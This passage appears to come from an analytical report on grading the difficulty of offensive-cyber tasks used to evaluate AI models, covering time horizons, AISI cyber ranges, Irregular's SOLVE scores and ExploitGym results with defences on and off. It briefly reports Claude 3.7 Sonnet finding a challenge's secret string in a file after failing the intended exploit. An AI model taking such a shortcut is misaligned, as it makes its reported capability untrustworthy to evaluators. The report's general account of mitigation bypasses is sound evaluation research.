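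Later results are less consistent. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave four models ten attempts at each Cybench task, and some did better on tasks labelled hard than on tasks labelled medium. This could be luck, since each level has few tasks, or some tasks that take people longer may suit a model better than quicker ones do. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a subset of Cybench at the first attempt, so the benchmark no longer separates the strongest models.

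Irregular's objections to first-solve time all apply to Cybench: teams choose when to start, some of the time is spent on computing, and some competitions attract stronger teams than others. With hints, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved a task with a first-solve time of 52 minutes, but Zhang and colleagues were reluctant to compare it with the tasks with 11-minute first-solve times because it came from a different competition.

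A first-solve time also depends on the number of teams, because it is the time of the fastest. Suppose teams take a median of four hours to solve a task, and one standard deviation is a factor of two. The fastest of 10 teams would typically finish in about 85 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 in about 26. The larger competition makes the same task look less than a third as hard. Several members of a team may also have worked on the task at once, so 26 elapsed minutes can represent a couple of hours of labour.

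First-solve time is a more reliable measure within a single competition. Irregular compared 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. First-solve time and the number of teams that solved each challenge, both on logarithmic scales, had an R² of 0.88, meaning that either accounts for 88% of the variation in the other. (Irregular's own difficulty scores had an R² of 0.72 with first-solve time.) One of the 16 challenges had no solves, and Irregular entered its time as 48 hours, the length of the competition, though the true figure could be far higher. The same problem arises for any task that nobody solves, and those tasks are at the top of a difficulty scale.

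### The time-horizon method

Human time grades the task. METR, a research non-profit, introduced a way to turn it into a grade for the model as well, called the time horizon. The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks and assign each a human time, either by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate.
2. Let the model attempt every task, preferably several times, and record how often it succeeds.
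3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 80%.
5. Repeat this for models released at different dates, and calculate how many months the horizon takes to double.

The curve can be written as

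P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with an H of 60 minutes and a b of 0.7:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
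| 8 hours | 11% |

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve, with a slope b of 0.35, would have an 80% horizon of only about 4 minutes. If a successor released ten months later had a 50% horizon of four hours, the horizon would have doubled twice, for a doubling time of five months.

A horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a one-hour horizon might take three minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

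The curve also may not show how an agent fails while it works, although it has been read that way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) traces this reading to Ord's 2025 proposal that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this, and Ord concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on.

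*Within-task hazards* argues that comparing tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent's failure rate declines as it works through a task. Suppose an agent is well suited to some exploits and almost always fails at others. The long tasks it completes will mostly be ones it is suited to, so its failure rate will appear to decline with length even if the rate is constant within every task. A low success rate on eight-hour exploits therefore doesn't show whether the agent failed because the tasks were long or because they required something it can't do at any length.

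### The AI Security Institute's cyber figures

AISI has applied the method to its own suite of hacking tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses measured expert times for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. With that limit, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

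In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

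The February figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates from METR's software engineering results. This is good evidence that the horizon was growing quickly, but weaker evidence for any particular rate, because AISI's estimate fell by 40% in three months and the next models broke the new trend as well.

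### Studies outside government

Working alone, Peters made the first independent attempt in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which combined five benchmarks with tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. A follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists the study's weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from competitions.

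Peters later formed Lyptus Research, which repeated the work in 2026 with ten professional security practitioners. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

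| Study | Human times | Recent doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | About 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% success |
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third of tasks timed, the rest estimated | 4.7 months | 16 minutes at 80% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Estimates for 291 tasks, calibrated with ten professionals | 5.7 months | About 3 hours at 50% success |

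Ten people would have had to complete about 29 tasks each to time all 291 once, so the Lyptus horizons probably still depend heavily on estimates.

The studies' doubling times agree fairly well, but their horizons don't. The increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings, but the models are only about eight months apart, which allows for fewer than two at either study's rate. Most of the increase must therefore come from changes in method, and the human times are an obvious possible cause. Peters used Cybench's first-solve times as the main anchor for estimating other competition tasks. When a reader objected that such times describe the fastest team and not a typical expert, Peters agreed that this could be a large part of why the horizons were so short.

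This pattern would appear if the human times were wrong by a roughly constant factor. If every task takes people five times as long as the researchers think, every model's horizon is five times too short, but the doubling time is unaffected. The doubling time would be wrong too if the factor were larger for long tasks than for short ones. Even when the trend is sound, the number of hours may not be reliable, and grading a single exploit depends on that number.

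### A 20-hour attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

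Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

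The 20 hours are the total for many small steps, which average less than 40 minutes each. Cybench's slowest task, with a first-solve time of nearly 25 hours, instead required combining several cryptographic insights, and none of the 2024 models could finish it even after Zhang and colleagues had pointed them to the right technique. A scale based on human time would place these two tasks close together, although the first mainly requires persistence and the second ingenuity. Similarly, when a model stalls partway through a range, AISI can't tell from the record whether the next step was too hard or the model had lost track of a long plan.

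The number of steps is no better a guide to difficulty. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but no model solved it until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The top of the scale

AISI's suite has almost no tasks left that the strongest models can't solve. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A logistic curve can't show where success drops off without failures in the data. If a model hardly ever fails, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200.

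Six tasks are also too few to establish 80% reliability. If they were a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. A model would have to solve 14 out of 14 for 95% confidence that its success rate is above 80%.

Near-perfect scores can hide real differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to their maximum scores, so the two models looked similar even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. METR's software tasks are also too easy to distinguish the strongest models, and the trend in *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, following METR's rule.

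AISI limits tokens when it measures horizons because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate one. The limit makes models comparable, but each horizon then applies to a particular token budget. In the Lyptus study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased a horizon from about three hours to 10.5 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

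The human timings are also weakest for the longest tasks. AISI has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, and a different expert might have been much faster or slower. Longer tasks would help, but timing three experts on each of 14 week-long tasks would take 1,680 hours of skilled work, assuming everyone finished. Experts who give up provide only a minimum time, and leaving them out would make the task look easier than it is.

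Even a week-long task would be short for exploit development. Half of the exploits in RAND's data took more than 22 days. Nobody knows how many of those days were spent working, but a 12-hour task is unlikely to represent these exploits. For exploits that take weeks or months, graders will mostly have to rely on expert estimates, and experts may disagree about hours as much as they do about CVSS metrics.

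## Structured difficulty scores for hacking challenges

A structured difficulty score turns an expert's answers to narrow questions, such as how much code there is to read or how many defences the exploit has to get past, into a number. An expert may be able to answer these questions even without being able to say how many weeks the exploit would take. The most detailed published example for exploits is SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), which Irregular released as version 0.5 in 2025.

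Challenge writers had split difficulty into parts before SOLVE. Rogers, of Cromulence, described two flaws in an entry for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between automated hacking systems, and rated both medium to discover, hard to prove and easy to fix. SOLVE also breaks each part down and combines the results.

### The four components

Someone solving a challenge generally reads the code, finds a flaw and develops an exploit. SOLVE has a component for each of these steps and a fourth for specialist knowledge. The rater scores the parts of each component, and a formula converts those scores into a component score from 0 to 10.

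| Component | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How hard it is to get the code into readable form, how hard it is to understand, how long it is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is, how many types of flaw are involved, and whether the flaw sits in one function or depends on several programs interacting |
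| Exploit development | How hard the main logic of the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to write the code that delivers it |
| Expert knowledge | How much knowledge the solver needs of a special field, such as cryptography |

Defeating a memory-safety mitigation and winning a race condition each count as one technique. The technique count is therefore the same for a strong mitigation as for a weak one, so the rater has to reflect that difference in the score for the exploit's main logic.

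When scoring exploit development, the rater assumes that the solver already knows the flaws, so a challenge can score high for discovery and low for exploitation. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) also rates detection and attack separately, but its attack rating can never be lower than its detection rating. A flaw that is very hard to find would therefore get a high attack rating even if exploiting it took a single request. The scale's lower levels refer to tools. Level 2 means a vulnerability scanner does nearly all the work, and level 4 can mean public attack tools are enough. Raters can easily check such definitions, but a flaw's rating would fall as soon as somebody published a tool for it.

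### Why the hardest part dominates

SOLVE combines the four components with a smooth maximum, a function whose result stays close to its largest input but rises a little when the other inputs are also high. This makes sense because a solver has to complete every step. If a challenge scores 9 for discovery and 1 for everything else, the smooth maximum is about 9, whereas the average is 3, which would rate the challenge as easy even though almost nobody would find the flaw.

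Irregular suggests dividing the scores into four bands:

| Score | Band | Who can usually solve the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top research skills |

SOLVE's difficulty bands have the same boundaries as the CVSS severity bands, so the two scores are easy to confuse. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 may be trivial to exploit, but almost no one should be able to solve a challenge with a SOLVE score of 9.8.

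Version 0.5 covers only challenges that supply the code, in source or compiled form. It excludes attacks on remote systems whose code the solver can't see, malware development, forensics and simulated attacks on networks. Its single score also doesn't show which skills a challenge needs. Two challenges that both score 7 could differ greatly in difficulty for a specialist in cryptography or memory corruption.

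The score describes the intended solution, so it can overstate what a solver did. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports that the model failed to exploit a race condition in one challenge, then searched the machine and found the secret string in a file. Irregular counts a run on its testing platform as successful if the challenge's secret string appears anywhere in the model's commands or output. Someone therefore has to check how the model got the string before crediting it with the challenge's difficulty, just as Wang and colleagues had to check which flaw each exploit used.

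### The test on a real competition

Irregular tested SOLVE on the same 16 DownUnderCTF challenges that it used to compare first-solve times with the number of successful teams. They covered attacks on running programs, reverse engineering, web applications and cryptography, and all were available from the start of the competition. The R² values were:

| Measures compared | R² |
|---|---|
| SOLVE score and the authors' label (beginner, easy, medium or hard) | 0.79 |
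| SOLVE score and the number of teams that solved the challenge (logarithmic scale) | 0.83 |
| SOLVE score and first-solve time (logarithmic scale) | 0.72 |
| Number of teams and first-solve time (both logarithmic) | 0.88 |

These are good results for a score that can be computed without running a competition. Irregular uses the 0.88 as a baseline and expects no predictor to beat it, which is slightly too strict. If the number of teams and the first-solve time are equally noisy measures of difficulty, and their errors are unrelated, a perfect measure of difficulty would have an R² of about 0.94 with each of them. Their errors are probably related, though, because both measures come from the same teams on the same weekend.

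Sixteen challenges are too few for precise estimates. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.57 to 0.94 for the number of teams and 0.37 to 0.90 for first-solve time. SOLVE could be nearly as good a measure of difficulty as the competition statistics, or a much worse one.

The challenges weren't a random sample either, because Irregular chose ones that spanned a wide range of difficulty. Telling a beginner's puzzle from a very hard one is easier than ranking several hard ones. If the scores had covered half as wide a range, with the same scatter around the line, the R² would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.55. Evaluators of the strongest models mostly need to tell hard challenges apart, so they may get a figure closer to the lower one.

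The comparison also doesn't establish that SOLVE is better than a one-word label from a challenge's author. Irregular calls the two comparable, but its article gives no R² between the labels and the number of teams, which is needed to compare them. Irregular also doesn't say whether the raters had already seen the competition's results. SOLVE clearly adds component scores, which show whether the work lies mostly in reading, searching or exploiting.

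Three of the 16 challenges, "pyny", "vrooom vroom" and "0day blog", had scores much higher or lower than expected from the competition results. Irregular blames this partly on known faults in version 0.5. For example, reverse-engineering challenges are officially out of scope, so the raters gave them a zero for vulnerability discovery, which sometimes produced odd totals. The formula also gives too little weight to how hard it is to make the code readable. If Irregular adjusts the formula to fix these cases, it will need new challenges to test whether the new version predicts better or merely fits the old ones.

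### Agreement between raters

No published study appears to have measured how closely two experts' SOLVE scores match. Irregular thinks that clearer definitions would help raters agree. But CVSS users disagreed even about cases that its documentation settles, which is a reason for caution.

Because the total is a smooth maximum of the component scores, disagreement about the hardest component affects it most, and disagreement about an easy component hardly affects it. Suppose two raters both score three of the four components at 3, but one gives exploit development an 8 and the other a 6. Their averages would differ by half a point, but their smooth maximums differ by nearly two points, so one rates the challenge Hard and the other Medium.

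Outsiders could run a small study of rater agreement with fairly little effort. The code of the DownUnderCTF challenges is public, and Irregular offers a calculator filled in with its own answers for all 16. New raters would only have to score the challenges before looking at those answers.

### SOLVE+ and whole operations

Writing an exploit is usually one part of an attack. In 2026 Irregular published SOLVE+, which scores complete operations such as those in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios for testing language models. SOLVE+ keeps vulnerability research and exploit development from SOLVE and adds four capabilities:

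- gathering information about the target
- operational security, which mainly means avoiding detection
- social engineering, or manipulating people
- planning and coordination.

Irregular left out physical access, which AI systems can't yet manage, and malware development, which it considers a mix of ordinary programming and skills already on the list.

The six capabilities divide into 21 parts, and a table describes what the scores mean for each part. For example, the size of the search for information scores 0 if the challenge states exactly which address and service to attack, 3 if the solver has to combine a few related sources, and 10 if the target actively works against the search. Written examples like these should help raters more than just asking them for a number from 0 to 10. Irregular also requires a colleague to review the scores before it uses a new scenario. This review can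 catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent rating because the reviewer starts from somebody else's scores.

The evaluator divides the scenario into steps and scores five of the capabilities at each step. Planning gets one score for the whole scenario. This formula combines the five:

Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the capability scores, n is the number of them (five), e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. In one of Irregular's examples, a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the rest. The calculation goes as follows:

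1. e^3.0 is 20.1 and e^1.9 is 6.7.
2. Each of the three zeros contributes e^0, which is 1, so the sum is 29.8.
3. Subtracting n − 1, which is 4, leaves 25.8. (The subtraction stops unused capabilities from raising the score.)
4. The natural logarithm of 25.8 is 3.2.

Avoiding detection therefore adds only 0.2 to the step. If both capabilities score 3.0, the sum after subtraction is 39.2 and the step score is 3.7.

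The formula can also be understood as adding up work. If each extra point multiplies the work by about 2.7, a capability with score c requires e^c units of work. The formula adds these amounts and converts the total back into points. Two equally hard tasks take twice the work of one, and doubling the work adds about 0.7 points, so two scores of 3.0 combine to about 3.7. Irregular describes a point only as a "semi-exponential increase in difficulty", so the multiplier shouldn't be taken too literally.

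The scenario score uses the same formula on the step scores and then adds a fifth of the planning score:

Scenario score = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where s₁ to sₙ are the step scores. Irregular applied it to a published exercise from MITRE, a US non-profit, that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The exercise has ten steps. The attacker gets into a first machine through a malicious document, takes what is in reach, replaces the initial malware with something quieter and eventually moves to a second machine. That move is the hardest step, at 3.4. Collecting data and sending it out scores 3.0, and a later collection step scores only 0.8, most of it for avoiding detection.

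The whole scenario scores 5.4, which is Medium, although each of its ten steps is Easy on its own. The planning score of 4.2 is divided by five and adds 0.84, so the steps together contribute about 4.6. The higher rating seems reasonable, because a newcomer who could manage each step might still fail to carry out all ten as one operation. But the size of the increase depends on the choice to divide by five, which Irregular calls its current best estimate from its own data.

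A score that adds up the work required may also understate how much reliability matters. A solver who completes each of ten steps 80% of the time will complete all ten only 11% of the time. In an earlier notice about SOLVE+, Irregular warned that the single score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate capability scores.

### How Anthropic has used the bands

Anthropic used SOLVE in early 2025 to decide which tests to give Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Challenges that scored 7.0 or higher were meant to rule out more dangerous abilities. Anthropic would run them only if the model solved Medium challenges in network attacks, attacks on running programs and at least one other category, or if experts judged that it made unsophisticated attackers significantly more capable. The model solved 13 of 23 Easy challenges and 4 of 13 Medium ones, so Anthropic skipped the hardest tests. Under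 a rule like this, whether a rater scores a challenge 6.9 or 7.0 can affect how thoroughly a laboratory tests a model.

Anthropic also attached working times to the bands, and changed them within three months:

| Band | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours |
| Medium | 3–5 hours | 1.5–4 hours |
| Hard | Well over 5 hours | Well over 4 hours |

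In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic calls the times "very rough" and says they are for one person working alone, not the fastest team in a competition. They also fit poorly with the SOLVE+ formula. The Medium band is about three points wide, so if each point meant 2.7 times as much work, a challenge at the top would take roughly 20 times as long as one at the bottom. Anthropic's later estimates for that band differ by less than a factor of three. Either a point represents much less extra time than the formula implies, or the times are badly off. A score can't be converted into hours until somebody times people on challenges with known SOLVE scores.

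The results for Claude Opus 4 are a modest test of whether the bands put challenges in the right order for a model. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeded.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Attacks on running programs | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
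| Networks | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | None in the set |
| Total | 23 of 29 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The Easy challenges were clearly easier for the model than the others. The gap between Medium and Hard could easily be due to chance. (Anthropic's categories add up to 58 challenges, but Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives 48 for the same evaluation, with a success rate of 65%. Both accounts imply that Opus 4 solved 31.)

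The network challenges have bands even though version 0.5 of SOLVE doesn't cover network attacks. Irregular's commercial platform likewise sorts evasion and network challenges into five levels based on SOLVE scores. SOLVE+ has since provided a proper way to score such tasks, but their earlier bands are less well supported than those for exploit challenges.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains how to reduce results like these to a single level. The evaluator plots the success rate at each difficulty level and finds where it crosses a chosen threshold, such as 10%. This resembles METR's time horizon, with difficulty levels in place of hours. On Anthropic's counts, Opus 4 would be at the Hard level with a 10% threshold but at the Easy level with a 50% threshold. These counts allow 30 tries, so success rates for single attempts would be lower.

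Newer models solve nearly all of these challenges. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 45 of the 49 challenges it was tested on in the same five categories. A fixed difficulty score lets evaluators describe the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.6 on the same scale, but it can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest challenge in the set.

### Irregular's interest

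Irregular designed the SOLVE scale, writes many of the challenges, scores them and often runs the tests. It also earns money from the laboratories whose models it grades. In a press release about raising $80 million, Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the millions and named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. OpenAI lists Irregular as an external cybersecurity tester. Irregular concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini posed no significant risk as offensive tools, partly because they could not solve hard challenges, and it referred readers to SOLVE for the definition of "hard".

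These interests could bias the scores in either direction. Alarming results might increase demand for Irregular's tests, while a client about to release a model might prefer reassuring ones. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders can't check because they can't score most of the challenges themselves. Irregular develops these privately for a good reason, which is to keep the solutions out of training data.

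Irregular describes SOLVE as an open standard that Anthropic and others have adopted, but its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* calls it "an internal scoring system". The method is public, but most of the scores that matter to laboratories are for private challenges.

Evidence that SOLVE is used outside the laboratories is weaker. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the UK government uses it. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reports the same, but Sequoia led Irregular's funding and has an interest in the company's reputation.

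### Difficulty for people and for models

When Irregular introduced SOLVE, it warned that difficulty scores for people and for models might come to diverge significantly. It chose to have SOLVE+ measure difficulty for people because it considered difficulty for models a less established concept.

That is a sensible choice for judging what a model adds to its user's abilities. If a model can do a step that normally needs an expert, someone without that skill can now get it done. Irregular uses SOLVE+ scores this way, to estimate the "uplift" a model provides. How much the model helps in practice depends on its reliability. One success in 30 attempts may be enough for an attacker who can test exploits privately, but not for one who will be noticed after the first failure.

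Human difficulty scores are less useful for predicting what a model will solve next. Opus 4 solved the only Hard reverse-engineering challenge it faced but missed two Easy and two Medium ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's model solved all 22 Medium and Hard challenges in one set at least once. Its average success rate, however, was 98% on network attacks, 91% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 56% on evasion. Differences in the mix of Medium and Hard challenges may explain some of that spread.

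The two kinds of difficulty could plausibly differ. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which used 50 tests from Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), found success rates of 40% on operational security and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It suggests that the operational security tests may have been easier for the model because they needed fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. SOLVE has no component for exact syntax, and a human expert can usually fix a syntax error in a minute or two. Conversely, SOLVE may overstate how much difficulty long code adds for a model, since a model reads much faster than a person.

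Irregular has started to adjust its difficulty ratings based on models' results. In FrontierCyber, its set of tests on real products, it estimates difficulty before each run and revises the estimate afterward. This should make the ratings more accurate for models, but less independent of the models' results.

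## How much mitigations reduce success

A grader needs to know how much harder a bypassed mitigation made the exploit, but neither SOLVE's count of techniques nor a CVSS vector measures the mitigation's strength. Software makers mostly address this by stating which defences they commit to supporting. Academics have calculated strength scores from the protected program, and AI evaluators now switch defences on and off and count how many exploits still work.

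### Boundaries and defence in depth

Microsoft divides the protections in Windows by what it promises about them. A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten, including those between ordinary programs and the kernel and between virtual machines. It intends to release a security update for any sufficiently severe flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary. It treats flaws in some security features, such as disk encryption, the same way.

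Microsoft promises less for defence-in-depth features because they have limits by design. It puts most of the familiar mitigations in this category, including address randomisation, non-executable memory (which stops an attacker from running data as code) and Control Flow Guard (which restricts where a program can jump). If someone bypasses one, Microsoft doesn't release a security update by default, though it may improve the feature in a later version. It reasons that the bypass does no harm by itself, because the attacker still needs a vulnerability that affects a security boundary, or some other way in, such as tricking a user.

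A grader can use this distinction to record whether an exploit crossed a boundary or only bypassed a mitigation, which is a step towards a result like that. But the categories don't rank defences by strength, because a mitigation may take months to bypass and a boundary may fail through one careless line of code. The list of boundaries also depends on what Microsoft is prepared to promise. Microsoft doesn't count the step from administrator to the main Windows kernel as a boundary, because an administrator can already turn off security features. An exploit for that step therefore doesn't count as crossing a boundary, however hard it was to write.

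Rewards for bypassing a specific mitigation put a monetary value on defeating it, as Google's $250,128 reward for MiraclePtr did. Microsoft says bounty programmes cover many of its defence-in-depth features, but it offers none for Control Flow Guard or kernel address randomisation. People use "bypassing" for both a general method that defeats a mitigation in many programs and a single exploit that uses a gap in one program. The general method is usually a far bigger achievement, so it matters which of the two a reward is for.

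### Scores that overstated protection

Control-flow integrity (CFI), the family of defences that includes Control Flow Guard, gives academics something to count. A program often reads the address of its next instruction from memory, where an attacker may have changed it. CFI checks the address against a set of permitted destinations before the program jumps. In 2013 Mingwei Zhang and R. Sekar introduced a score for such defences called average indirect target reduction (AIR), which is the average share of destinations that the defence rules out:

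AIR = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (1 − Tⱼ ÷ S)

Here n is the number of these indirect jumps in the program, Tⱼ is the number of destinations the defence permits for jump j, and S is the number of possible destinations without the defence.

Suppose a program has a million possible destinations and the defence permits 10,000 of them for every jump. Its AIR is 99%, but the attacker can still choose from 10,000 destinations and may need only a few. A stricter defence that permits 100 destinations has an AIR of 99.99%, so removing 99% of the remaining choices adds less than one percentage point. The average can also hide a weak spot. If 99 jumps have one permitted destination each and the hundredth has no protection, the AIR is again about 99%.

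Zhang and Sekar's own defence scored almost 99%. In 2014 two research groups, led by Enes Göktaş and Lucas Davi, published attacks that kept within the rules of this kind of CFI, and Göktaş's group demonstrated theirs with an exploit for Internet Explorer. A year later Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Control-Flow Bending*, tested the strictest policy of this type that would still let programs run normally. Powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six real programs they examined. (Carlini later helped to develop ExploitGym.)

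Counts of reusable code fragments have a similar weakness. An attacker who can't add code to a program can instead string together short fragments of the program's existing code, called gadgets. Researchers who remove unused features from software have often measured the security gain by how many gadgets disappeared. In 2019 Michael Brown and Santosh Pande showed that a program could lose a large share of its gadgets and still leave an attacker enough to build an exploit. Removing features sometimes introduced new, useful gadgets, but this wasn't visible from the lower total.

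Both scores measure how much the defence removed, but difficulty depends on what remains and how long someone needs to find a usable combination. It is easier to learn this by having someone try.

### ExploitGym with the defences off

ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. Of its 898 instances, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code that the target should not allow and use that access to retrieve a secret string from a separate copy of the target.

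Wang and colleagues tried to ensure that agents could read the file only through an exploit. They disabled functions in V8's test program that would have read it directly, and excluded script interpreters that already give their users access to files. They also rebuilt the ordinary programs without the testing tools that stop a program at its first memory error, since those tools would have stopped any exploit.

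The mitigations were off in the main run, where Mythos Preview wrote its 157 exploits. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 instances, GPT-5.4 on 54, and the other four models on at most 15 each. Successful runs by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took 50 to 55 minutes on average. GPT-5.5's attempts, including failures, cost an estimated $34.55 each, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark and $259 per counted exploit. Its successful attempts averaged $23, so most of the spending went to failed attempts.

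Models can fail tasks in this benchmark for reasons other than the difficulty of the exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused 23. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. Some flaws may be unexploitable, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every instance. The models exploited 239 of the 898 instances across all runs, including longer ones.

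These figures also describe models with their developers' safety filters off. When turned back on for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's default filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit.

### The same exploits with the defences on

Wang and colleagues then reran each model's successful instances with standard mitigations enabled. For ordinary programs, these were address randomisation, stack canaries and a build setting that lets the program itself load at a random address. For V8, they were address randomisation and its memory sandbox. For the kernel, they were its own form of randomisation and a restriction on user namespaces.

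| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
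| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Testing with and without mitigations, while keeping the flaw, the model and the time limit the same, gives much better evidence about a defence than comparing benchmarks does. The mitigations reduced the number of exploits by 71% for Mythos Preview and by more than 82% for GPT-5.5.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the attacking model. In V8, Mythos Preview kept 45% of its exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, a gap too large to explain by chance alone. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 kept the larger share (36% against 25%), although the numbers are small. The two models started from different lists of exploited flaws, which may account for part of these gaps. Even so, the table doesn't support assigning a fixed amount of difficulty to V8's defences, since a test of Claude Opus 4.6 alone would have suggested that they stop every exploit.

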